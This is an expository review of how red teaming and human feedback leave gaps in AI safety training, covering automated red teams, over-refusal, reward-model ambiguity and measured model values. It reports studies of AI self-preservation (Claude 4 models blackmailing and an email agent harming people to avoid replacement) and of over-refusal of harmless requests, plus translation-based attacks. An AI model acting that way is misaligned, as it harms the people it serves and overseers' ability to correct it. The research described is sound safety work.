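Distaste also affected who did the testing, according to one of only two women in the study. She said the company kept testing for AI-generated pornography, but men who were uneasy about it moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the task to women, whom they saw as less likely to quit. The study's sample is too small to show how common any of these pressures are, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience of red teaming.

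Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that AI red teaming has become too narrow and should question a project from the start, including whether it needs AI at all. Most current work looks for flaws in a finished model and pays less attention to the people and systems around it.

### What a lack of findings means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that a red team's failure to find a risk doesn't necessarily mean the risk is low, particularly when the team has limited access or resources. The team's composition, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the model's access to tools can all affect which risks the testing covers.

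*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise acknowledges that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities, and says that systems of several interacting agents are particularly hard to test.

One safeguard is open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for new kinds of harm without a fixed list. In December 2025, SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, published a review of 12 developers' safety frameworks, the documents that explain how each company plans to manage severe risks. The review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the frameworks against 65 criteria, and the median overall score was 18%.

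Every company scored between 0 and 10% on finding unknown risks through open-ended red teaming. A score of 10% means that the document barely acknowledges the idea. Amazon and G42 suggested that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said that it might test for "emerging risks". No company described a process for discovering new categories of harm.

The scores cover what companies promised in these documents, not what they did. For example, Anthropic had described open-ended red teaming in its 2022 research, but the reviewers did not count research papers because the practice might have stopped. Anthropic also released a new version of its framework in February 2026, after the assessment. The frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, so a poor score is weak evidence of how a company tests for cruelty or bad advice. It does mean outsiders can't hold the company to a commitment to look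 for unfamiliar severe risks.

### Public red-teaming exercises

Recruiting different testers is another way to find omissions. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) cites STAR, a 2024 red-teaming framework, as evidence that evaluators catch the failures their own backgrounds prepare them to expect. Kennedy and colleagues similarly argue that in-house teams are not diverse enough and favour the developer's categories of harm over those users might choose.

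Kennedy and colleagues describe three public exercises held in 2024:

- A pilot with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, enrolled 457 adults. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make factual errors, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers.
- At CAMLIS, a cybersecurity conference, a team selected from the pilot's 30 highest scorers tested office software for six categories of risk.
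- Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran a challenge on bias across nine countries and languages.

These exercises brought in people a company might never hire, and the Singapore challenge produced data for new benchmarks. But the organisers still chose the scenarios, so a volunteer in the first exercise who worried about a harm unrelated to meals, travel or films had no obvious way to test for it. The organisers also chose the second team from the first exercise's top scorers, which favoured people who were good at the tasks already set.

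Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom worked for the nonprofit that ran the exercises, do not report how many harms the exercises found that the developers had not already listed. Organisers would need that count to show that a public exercise improves coverage.

### Can automated red teaming close the gaps?

An automated red team is a program, usually built from language models, that writes attacks and judges the replies. It can write as many tests about self-harm as about fraud. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system's tests were as diverse as human-curated ones across the 314 risks in the AIR taxonomy. Automation is a strong remedy when testers avoid a subject that is already on the list of risks.

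Practitioners have been slower to rely on automated red teaming. Ren and colleagues asked 15 red teamers about automated tools. Eleven had high hopes for them but did not depend on the ones available, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. According to the Singapore Consensus, the best current methods combine automated and manual attacks.

Gaikwad objects that an automated attacker searches a list of harms more thoroughly but does not identify what the list lacks. AutoRedTeamer took its 314 risks from a taxonomy people had compiled from laws and policies. It also used a language model to judge whether each attack had succeeded. If the judge does not classify an output as harmful, the system records the attack as a failure and gets no signal to pursue it.

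Automated judges miss whole kinds of harm. Wan and colleagues applied eight of them to the same 1,040 replies from two older Llama models. Attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. The paper's first author, who served as the human annotator, found rates of 4.2% and 5.0%.

OpenAI's moderation tool, which has no category for misinformation, missed 35 of the 48 replies that the annotator considered successful attacks. Twenty-three of those 35 answered requests for misinformation. An automated red team that used this tool to judge replies could produce thousands of fake news stories and record most of them as harmless. The human labels reflect one person's judgement, so some of them may be wrong.

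Gaikwad also ran a small test of coverage across languages. A Llama model with eight billion parameters gave no unsafe replies to 75 harmful requests in English, though by the rule of three its true rate could still be as high as 4%. The model gave unsafe replies to 35 (9.3%) of 375 machine translations of those requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Another model labelled the replies, and no native speakers checked them.

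This result shows that a safety test in English can give false reassurance about other languages. It isn't evidence that automation is unable to find missing harms, because the requests covered the same harms in every language. Gaikwad's own test was also automated, and could run on a laptop once somebody had thought of testing in Yoruba.

The history of computer security gives the objection better support. Academic cryptographers spent years checking the mathematics that protected banking systems. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud and found that almost all of it came from faulty installation, mistakes in use and weak human procedures. More thorough mathematical checks would not have revealed these problems.

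A capable language model might now notice some omissions if a developer asked it what a taxonomy lacked. Gaikwad says the objection would be weakened if an automated attacker limited to an English-centred taxonomy found harms specific to other cultures as often as evaluators from those cultures do, but the paper does not include that experiment.

Developers can also add harms to their lists after release, when users report them. Gaikwad points out that public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on English-language news, so some victims are much less likely than others to appear in them. Shame or fear of prosecution could stop people from reporting the harms that testers were least willing to examine.

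## The view that models extend their values to unlabelled cases

Some developers expect a model to behave well even on subjects its annotators avoided. They reason that the model has already learnt concepts such as cruelty and consent from the human writing used in pretraining, so human feedback only has to make the model act on them. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, relies on this idea. Anthropic explains the reasons for its guidance so that Claude can choose well in "situations that such rules might fail to anticipate". Ouyang and colleagues hoped that InstructGPT would carry its training into new areas because they considered it "prohibitively expensive" to have people supervise a model on every task.

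### How a few labels could govern many cases

The argument has four steps:

1. In pretraining, a model forms concepts such as cruelty, honesty and consent, which apply to far more situations than annotators will ever see.
2. Annotators' choices fit some of these concepts and rule out others.
3. Training makes the model act on the concept the annotators had in mind, and not on a narrower or broader one that fits the same choices.
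4. The model then applies that concept wherever it recognises it, including in cases nobody labelled.

The argument depends mainly on step 3. Suppose annotators mark down 200 replies that mock people in everyday chats. Either a dislike of cruelty or a dislike of rude words would explain their choices. A model that learnt to avoid rude words would refuse to swear in a joke but might still help with a politely worded plan to torment a child.

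If training does select the right concept, it can do so with few labels. For example, if 1,024 concepts could each explain what annotators like, and each label rules out half of those remaining, ten labels leave one. A learner with no concepts that had to memorise a verdict for each combination of 20 yes-or-no features would need more than a million labels. Real labels rule out fewer concepts, and no number of them can distinguish between two concepts that agree on every labelled case.

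### What InstructGPT carried into new areas

Ouyang and colleagues looked at whether InstructGPT's training would extend to people who had not labelled its data. The annotators who labelled the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group who produced no training data. These figures measure agreement within each group, so they don't show that the two groups liked the same replies. In a more informative experiment, the team divided its annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the annotators whose choices were in the training data.

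The reward models had therefore learnt preferences that the annotators shared, and few of their personal quirks. But all the annotators were recruited through the same vendors, and most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. If they also shared an aversion to some subject, testing on the fifth group would not reveal it.

The evidence about new tasks is less formal. More than 96% of the training data was in English, and the team generally told annotators to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge. InstructGPT could still write a story in French about a time-travelling frog and answer a question about a piece of code. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurred. They also noticed that the model often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

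The same paper also reports a case where InstructGPT appears not to have generalised well. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories instead of questioning the premise. The researchers suspect this happened because few training prompts contained false premises.

InstructGPT produced much more toxic output than GPT-3 when explicitly asked for toxic text. During training, annotators had put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm. They rewarded following instructions most, and the model extended that habit to instructions many of them would have found repugnant. This supports the claim that a model can apply a learnt concept well beyond its training examples, but it also shows that the model's behaviour in new cases depends heavily on which concept it learnt.

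### How far a small safety dataset reaches

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues tested how many examples it takes to make a model refuse harmful requests. They randomly sampled 2,000 questions from Anthropic's 2022 red-team attacks, so the crowdworkers who wrote those attacks had chosen the subjects. GPT-3.5 turned the questions into instructions and wrote safe replies, most of them refusals. The team then trained three small open models on 20,000 ordinary examples mixed with between 100 and 2,000 of these safety examples.

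Without the safety examples, one model gave unsafe replies to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially with no clear loss of general ability. The test instructions were new, and some concerned topics like dangerous household advice.

These results are encouraging for efforts to cover many harms with few labels. However, Bianchi and colleagues did not label the test instructions by category, so they could not tell whether the models stayed more harmful on some subjects than on others. The models could have improved on average without improving on the subjects red teamers had avoided.

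Another result bears on whether training selected the intended concept. Even the model trained without safety examples gave safe answers when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, yet it would write in support of the same claim on request. It apparently had the relevant concept but had not learnt to act on it, much as the argument supposes.

The second is less favourable to this view. Models trained on questions such as "How do I break into a house?" complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on requests to write a guide to burglary. Someone who understood why helping burglars is wrong would not need separate lessons for questions and instructions. The models had learnt something partly tied to the wording of the examples.

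### Training on rules and reasons

Several newer methods supply the reasons that ordinary preference data leaves out. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), work of this kind improves generalisation to safety scenarios outside the training data.

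*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that trains models to reason about whatever principles they are given. On principles left out of training, the trained models' replies won 82.5–94.7% of comparisons against models that only had the principles in their instructions, and 66.8–86.9% against models that were also told to reflect on them. The advantage extended to medical and financial principles, which were unlike those used in training. These win rates measure how often one reply was better than another, not how often the better reply followed the principle. The method also requires someone to write the principles, so it can help with a subject annotators avoided only if a developer has thought to include it.

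Anthropic's research on blackmail by its Claude 4 models compares actions and reasons more directly. The company generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a temptation similar to those in its tests and did not give in. Training on them reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%, although Anthropic had expected it to work well because the scenarios were so close to the test. The researchers then produced transcripts in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning, and the rate fell to about 3%. It fell to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

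Training on advice to users with ethical dilemmas achieved the same 1% rate with about 1/28 of the text. This result depended heavily on a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%, close to the starting rate.

This is only partly encouraging for a developer with a labelling gap. Reasons taught in one setting carried over to a very different one, but correct behaviour taught without reasons barely carried over to scenarios much like those in training, and most human feedback consists of verdicts without reasons. The researchers also selected transcripts using scores from the model that scored replies in Anthropic's RLHF. The results were worse than with the first set, which they attribute to that model's poor grasp of appropriate behaviour in those scenarios.

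Anthropic tested three kinds of misconduct, mostly on its small and mid-sized models, and does not claim to have ruled out others.

### Choosing between two values that fit the same labels

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested step 3 of the argument with an experiment about cheese. They trained two copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could come from liking affordable things or from liking American things.

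Before this training, each copy read a different set of artificial documents, one explaining the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. The copy that read about affordability went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The labels were identical, so the documents must have determined which value each copy extended.

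The experiment supports the claim that a model can apply a value to cases very unlike its labelled examples. It also shows that identical labels can lead to different values, and in this case the developers' explanation determined which value the model learned. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents had to present the behaviour as a direct consequence of the value, and mentioning the value near the behaviour was apparently not enough.

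Li and colleagues then tried the method on a serious problem, an email agent that could harm people to avoid being replaced. They gave two open models documents explaining why self-preservation can distort judgement, followed by ordinary conversations that showed the desired conduct. Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. For comparison, they trained the models on conversations with written-out reasoning, imitating the first stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which left misconduct at 48% and 14%. OpenAI's full method adds a stage of reinforcement learning, so the comparison probably understates how well that method works. With much more training data, the first-stage imitation nearly eliminated misconduct in the second model too.

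The researchers also asked whether explanations generalise better than detailed rules. They started with five rules and wrote two longer versions of equal length, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that split them into many specific subrules. Both reduced misconduct, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm. In one model, such reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

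This suggests a way to cover material that people cannot bear or are not allowed to label. A child protection specialist could explain why sexualising a child is wrong, and which cases are difficult, without producing an example. None of these experiments tested the approach on such material. They used subjects such as cheese and office blackmail, and any annotator could have judged the replies without distress.

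### When a model extends a value too far

The main objection to relying on generalisation is that a model can extend a value too far. In over-refusal, for example, a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Bianchi and colleagues found that a model trained on 2,000 safety examples responded too cautiously to more than half of 50 safe prompts, which included questions about killing weeds and shooting a photograph.

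They suspect that the training data contained too few near misses, which are harmless requests that look harmful. Suppose every training request containing the word "kill" is about killing a person, and the right reply is always a refusal. The model can fit this data by refusing requests about killing people or by refusing any request that contains the word "kill". Nobody has labelled a question about killing weeds, so the data doesn't determine which rule the model learns.

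*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) repeated the method on newer models with 1,000 safety examples. Two of the three models resisted more than 90% of harmful requests, but refusals of prompts that only seemed toxic rose above 20%. According to the paper, these mistaken refusals occur because an update that makes a model more likely to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse others that it represents similarly. This spillover allows a few labels to protect against harmful requests nobody labelled, but it also makes the model more likely to refuse harmless ones.

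More safety data doesn't always make over-refusal worse. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) found that refusal of safe prompts stayed fairly stable in most models as the number of unsafe training samples grew. The exception was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the safest model in the study, which refused more than 20% of safe prompts after training on nearly 4,000 unsafe samples.

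Commercial systems differ widely in how often they refuse requests for help with protein design. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 such requests, grouped in threes. The requests in each group described the same task, but one involved a harmless human protein, one a protein from a dangerous microbe, and one a protein from a toxin or tightly controlled pathogen. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models.

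Weidener and colleagues scored how well each model distinguished the levels of risk, where 0 means no discrimination and 1 is perfect. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often, so a high refusal rate did not mean good judgement. When the researchers changed the system prompt (the background instructions that accompany each request) in a smaller test of five models, the refusal rates of the three models from companies other than Anthropic varied by 27 to 87 percentage points. A model with a settled concept of biological danger should not change its answers so much when the danger stays the same.

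Some refusals have little to do with the values a model has learnt. Developers often run separate filters that block requests or responses. Weidener and colleagues attribute nearly all of the outright refusals from Anthropic's models to the company's service rather than to case-by-case reasoning, because they carried the same policy code. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions put to Claude Fable 5.

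Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different filters, distinguishes refusals by the model from blocking by the filters. The model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but Fable's filters still blocked some legitimate work. The model also gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. By contrast, Anthropic reports that on cybersecurity tasks for coding agents, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

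An index launched on 1 December pairs harmful and harmless requests of the same type, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out subjects where the right reply is a matter of judgement, such as bias and manipulation. The boundary between harmful and harmless requests is hardest to draw on these subjects, and annotators may prefer not to take a position on them.

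### Can labels near the boundary correct it?

People who defend this view reply that over-refusal is a small, local fault. They think the model has roughly the right concept, and that a modest number of labelled examples of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would teach it not to refuse them.

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) provides indirect support for this view. Kim and Kim trained small models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests with safe replies. In one version, each safe reply opened with a stock refusal and then gave a reason. In another, it gave only the reason. Without the stock refusal, Llama-3.1-8B answered more of the safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, rising from 39% to 71% on one test and from 41% to 60% on another. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one set and rose from 2% to 6% on the other. When the reason named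 the specific act requested, the model answered 80% of the safe prompts on the first test.

The researchers added no near misses, so the boundary moved only because the replies changed. Giving the same stock refusal to every harmful request seems to encourage a model to rely on surface features such as alarming words. The result fits the view that a model has a usable concept that poor training data can obscure. But the best version failed to answer a fifth of the safe prompts on that test, and small open models may not behave like the largest commercial ones.

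A direct test would train a model on near misses from some subjects and check whether it improves on others. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses part of this design. It tests a model on pairs of requests kept out of training, 1,539 that deserve a refusal and 1,539 that deserve an answer, and reports the refusal rate for each group. To learn whether a few labels are enough, a developer would also need to vary the number of boundary labels and keep whole subjects out of training.

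The number of labels needed depends on how well each correction generalises. If training on requests about killing weeds also improves answers to questions about poisons and abuse, a few hundred pairs of requests might be enough. If each topic needs its own 50 pairs, the 44 topics in SORRY-Bench would require 4,400 labelled requests, and the 314 risks in AIR-Bench would require 31,400, about as many prompts as annotators ranked for InstructGPT. A large company could afford either number, though each new language or type of agent could add to it.

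Near misses are also easier to label than the harmful material itself. An annotator doesn't have to read anything illegal to decide that a model should answer a survivor who asks how to report childhood abuse. Weidener and colleagues avoided case-by-case judgements by assigning risk levels from public lists of pathogens and toxins. And an annotator can label a harmful request "refuse" without seeing what the model would have produced.

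This works less well when the same request can get either an acceptable or an unacceptable reply. A novelist may want a truthful scene about abuse that does not eroticise it, and a doctor may need to know how a nerve agent affects the body without learning how to make one. To correct where the model draws the line in these cases, somebody has to read and judge both kinds of reply, and those judgements are missing from the data because of disgust, danger and the law.

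## The view that pretraining and chance fill the gaps

Training on labels rules out only the behaviour that conflicts with them. Many reward models can fit the same labels but score unlabelled behaviour differently. On this view, a model's behaviour in a labelling gap depends on what it learned in pretraining, on details of the training method, and on chance, such as the random numbers used to start a training run.

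### Two weights that fit the same labels

A reward model with only two features is enough to show the problem. It checks whether a reply is rude and whether it is dangerous, and computes

score = −(a × rude + b × dangerous)

Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, so a is the penalty for rudeness and b the penalty for danger. Suppose the rude replies in the labelled data are exactly the dangerous ones. This could happen if annotators saw abusive threats, but the developer never dared to show them polite instructions for making a weapon.

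When annotators compare a rude, dangerous reply with a polite, safe one, they choose the second 88% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a score gap of 2, so a + b must equal 2. The data doesn't determine how the 2 is divided between a and b.

| Weights (a, b) | Penalty if rude and dangerous | Penalty if polite but dangerous | Penalty if rude but safe |
|---|---|---|---|
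| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

All three pairs of weights predict the same result for every labelled comparison, so they would do equally well on a test drawn from the same data. Another million labels of the same kind would only make the estimate of a + b more precise. Yet with weights of (2, 0), polite instructions for a weapon score the same as a polite refusal, and any small bonus for helpfulness would make the instructions score higher.

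### What breaks the tie

Training still has to end with one pair of weights. One influence on the result is regularisation, a term that developers add to training to favour some solutions, usually simpler ones. A common form, weight decay, penalises the sum of the weights' squares. That sum is 4 for (2, 0) and (0, 2) but 2 for (1, 1), so weight decay favours (1, 1). Another common form penalises the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, which is 2 for all three pairs, so it favours none of them. Neither penalty depends on whether danger matters more than rudeness.

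Pretraining can change the result by making some features stronger than others. Suppose the pretrained model represents rudeness three times as strongly as danger, so that the rude feature has a value of 3 in a rude reply. The labels now fix 3a + b at 2, and weight decay picks a = 0.6 and b = 0.2. A rude but harmless reply loses 1.8 points, while a polite but dangerous one loses 0.2. The annotators made the same choices as before, but the reward model has learnt mostly about manners because the rudeness feature was stronger.

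The result also depends on the starting weights. Without regularisation, each step of ordinary training moves a and b by the same amount, because the two features always appear together, so the difference between the weights never changes. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), but one that starts at (1, 0) ends at (1.5, 0.5), and one that starts at (0, 1) ends at (0.5, 1.5). If the starting weights are random, the penalty for polite danger depends partly on chance.

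Real reward models can have billions of weights, and their features change during training, so nobody can work out the result by hand like this. But a model with more weights can generally fit the same labels in more ways.

### How much the comparisons can settle

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove a general result about what a reward model can learn from comparisons. They assume, as in the example, that the true score is a weighted sum of known features. In a language model, these features usually come from the pretrained model with its last layer removed.

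Let e be the error in the learnt weights, and let x be the difference between the features of the two replies in a comparison. In simplified form, the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√(average of (e · x)²) ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features, and C does not depend on n. The left side is the typical error in the score gaps between replies that annotators compared. Collecting four times as many comparisons roughly halves the upper bound on that error.

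The data therefore limits the error only in directions that the comparisons span, meaning combinations of features that can be built from the differences x. In the two-weight example, every difference is (1, 1). If the true weights are (0, 2) and the learnt weights are (2, 0), then e is (2, −2), and e · x is 2 − 2 = 0. The measured error is zero even though the reward model ignores danger. In directions that the comparisons do not span, only an assumed cap on the overall size of the weights limits the error.

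The same mathematics gives some support to the opposite view, that values extend to cases nobody labelled. Suppose annotators also compare rude but harmless replies with polite, harmless ones. These comparisons determine a, and since a + b is already known, they also determine b. The reward model can then correctly score a polite but dangerous reply, even though no annotator has read one.

This works only if pretraining has supplied a usable feature for danger and the penalties add together. If polite instructions are more dangerous because readers trust them more, the calculation gives the wrong answer. When developers can collect more labels, Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing pairs of replies that differ in ways past comparisons cover poorly. In a labelling gap, those may be the pairs annotators least want to see, but the example suggests that milder comparisons can sometimes replace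 them.

### Scoring uncertain replies low

A developer who can't get the missing comparisons can adopt pessimism, a rule that gives replies a low score where the data leaves their value uncertain. In the version Zhu and colleagues analyse, the developer judges the model's behaviour by the least favourable set of weights that is plausible given the data. If the plausible weights in the example are all the non-negative pairs that add up to 2, the worst case for a polite but dangerous reply is (0, 2). The reply then scores −2, and training steers the model away from it even though no annotator marked it down.

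Pessimism can make a large difference. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible replies in which a model that chooses using the best-fitting weights falls short of the best choice by at least 0.1 on average, however large the number of comparisons, n. With pessimism, the shortfall shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√n.

Pessimism also gives low scores to good replies that are unfamiliar. A rude but harmless reply gets −2 as well, because (2, 0) is also plausible. A blunt warning not to touch a live cable would therefore score no better than an abusive reply with instructions for a weapon. The shortfall allowed by the paper's guarantee also grows when the data covers the best reply poorly. In that case, the guarantee is for performance close to that of the best well-covered alternative. On a subject that annotators avoided, that alternative may be a refusal, so pessimism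 could worsen over-refusal for users who need a careful answer.

Exact pessimism may not be directly usable with a neural network. Zhu and colleagues point out that developers already use a substitute, the penalty in InstructGPT's training for drifting from the earlier model. But the penalty preserves the earlier model's behaviour, and on subjects that the demonstrations used to train that model also missed, its behaviour comes largely from pretraining.

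### Values that reward models inherit

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it may start with leanings of its own. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such leanings in ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, two families of openly available language models. They gave each reward model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer.

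One developer trained reward models on the Gemma and Llama families with the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

The other models differed in the same way. The researchers used a standard psychological word list that separates agency (individual goals, with words like "success") from communion (relationships, with words like "friends"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When the question was about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The difference was moderate, and both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

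Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from small Gemma and Llama models, using identical data and settings to rule out other explanations. In a run with about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two families was widest at the start, narrowed, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. The families came close only in runs with roughly 100,000 preferences or more. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. An existing pair of reward models still differed markedly after more than 630,000, although their training method was designed to preserve some abilities of the underlying language model and may have preserved its leanings too.

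The original pretrained models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, before any instruction tuning. This strongly supports the pretraining part of the view. General preference data probably contains few direct comparisons of love with freedom, so the labels left the base model's preference largely in place. The narrowing also suggests that enough labels can shift values that few of them address directly.

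However, the experiments used one-word answers, which are very different from advice to a user in distress, and people don't avoid comparisons such as love with freedom because they find them disgusting or illegal. The experiments also don't measure how much depends on chance, because the team fixed the random seeds, which determine the random choices in a training run. Christian and colleagues distinguish their result from "model multiplicity", in which models with similar test scores differ internally or on individual cases. Changing the seed can produce such differences, but measuring them would require training several reward models that differ only in their seeds.

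### Where written rules leave room

Written constitutions, also called model specifications, could settle questions that annotators never reached. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tests how far they do so.

The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They paired values at random and had language models write requests in which the two conflicted. In one, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each value. The twelve models diverged substantially on over 70,000 of the more than 300,000 requests. The researchers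 designed the requests to force a choice, so this proportion does not show how often models diverge in ordinary use.

Models from the same developer often made similar choices. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. Inherited tendencies could explain this pattern, but so could differences in the companies' feedback data and specifications, and Zhang and colleagues do not separate these causes.

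Five of the models came from OpenAI and shared a published specification, so differences between specifications cannot explain their disagreements. They still disagreed strongly in 26,295 scenarios after the team removed near-duplicates. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all of OpenAI's models declined to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some suggested other ways to stay safe, and others offered nothing more. The model judges rated every answer compliant, so the specification did not determine how much help the user received.

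Gaps in the written rules are only one reason for such differences. Some principles also conflict, such as the principle of assuming that a user has good intentions and that of withholding information that might cause harm. OpenAI's five models also differ in size and training. The study is therefore good evidence that written rules leave many choices open, but it doesn't show that those choices are settled by chance.

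The dataset also has a gap much like those in human feedback. Safety measures blocked many attempts to generate scenarios about serious biological and chemical risks, so the study covers these subjects thinly. Models may diverge more or less there than elsewhere.

### Trade-offs that nobody set out to teach

Developers probably do not pay annotators to decide how many American lives are worth one Japanese life, but researchers can still calculate a rate from models' answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500 and asked which outcome each model would prefer. They then fitted a number, called a utility, to each outcome to predict the models' choices. The larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

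For lives saved in each country, the team fitted a curve:

U(N) = k × ln(N) + m

where N is the number of lives and k and m are constants for that country. If two countries have the same k, one life in the first is worth exp((m₁ − m₂)/k) lives in the second. With k at 1 and a difference of 2.3 between the two values of m, the rate is about 10. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, the researchers calculated that roughly ten lives in the United States traded for one in Japan. GPT-4o's choices also placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

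Under the formula, the size of such a rate is very sensitive to the difference in m. Halving that difference from 2.3 to 1.15 cuts the rate from 10 to about 3. The wording of the question adds further doubt, because a model asked which state of the world it prefers may be choosing the more welcome news, not deciding whom to save.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested how stable these preferences are in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They put similar choices to five models, sometimes with no context and sometimes as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

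Some of the changes concerned serious matters. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. The same was true for two regions when it was writing the video script, and for none in the other three contexts. Rewording had much less effect than context in a related test of how Llama-3.3-70B ranked countries. Changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, while paraphrasing the question did so in three of 30.

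This critique weakens the idea that a model puts a fixed value on a human life, but it has limits. The five models tested did not include GPT-4o, and a rate of ten to one could fall by a factor of 2.47 and still be about four to one. A model writing a Reddit post may also be responding to what its user seems to expect. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate this from a change in the model's own preferences.

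Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found significant limitations in the surveys researchers use to measure models' cultural values. Even when a model's choices are consistent, they may reveal little about how it behaves. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven recent models. These utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting with 94.4% accuracy on average, but the paper reports a gap between them and the models' behaviour.

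The instability does not support the claim that models extend the values they were taught. A model that had learnt to value people equally and applied this everywhere should give rates close to one in every context. Instead, the rates vary with the writing task, as one would expect if nothing in training had settled the question. But the view that pretraining and chance fill the gaps can explain both a stable bias and an unstable one. This makes it hard to refute, so these measurements support it less than they might seem to.

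### Do most of the possible fits ever occur?

Defenders of generalisation have a good reply to the two-weight example. The example treats (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) as equally likely, but real models begin with strong tendencies, many of which they share. If pretraining on human writing reliably leads models to give danger more weight than manners, a model that ignores danger in polite requests may be possible in theory but never appear in practice.

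There is evidence that models share tendencies. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable, and suggested that overlapping pretraining data was the cause. For *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. The median correlation between two models' rankings of ten question types was about 0.79. Correlations were lower for professional work in nine industries, mostly around 0.5 to 0.6, with a few near or below zero.

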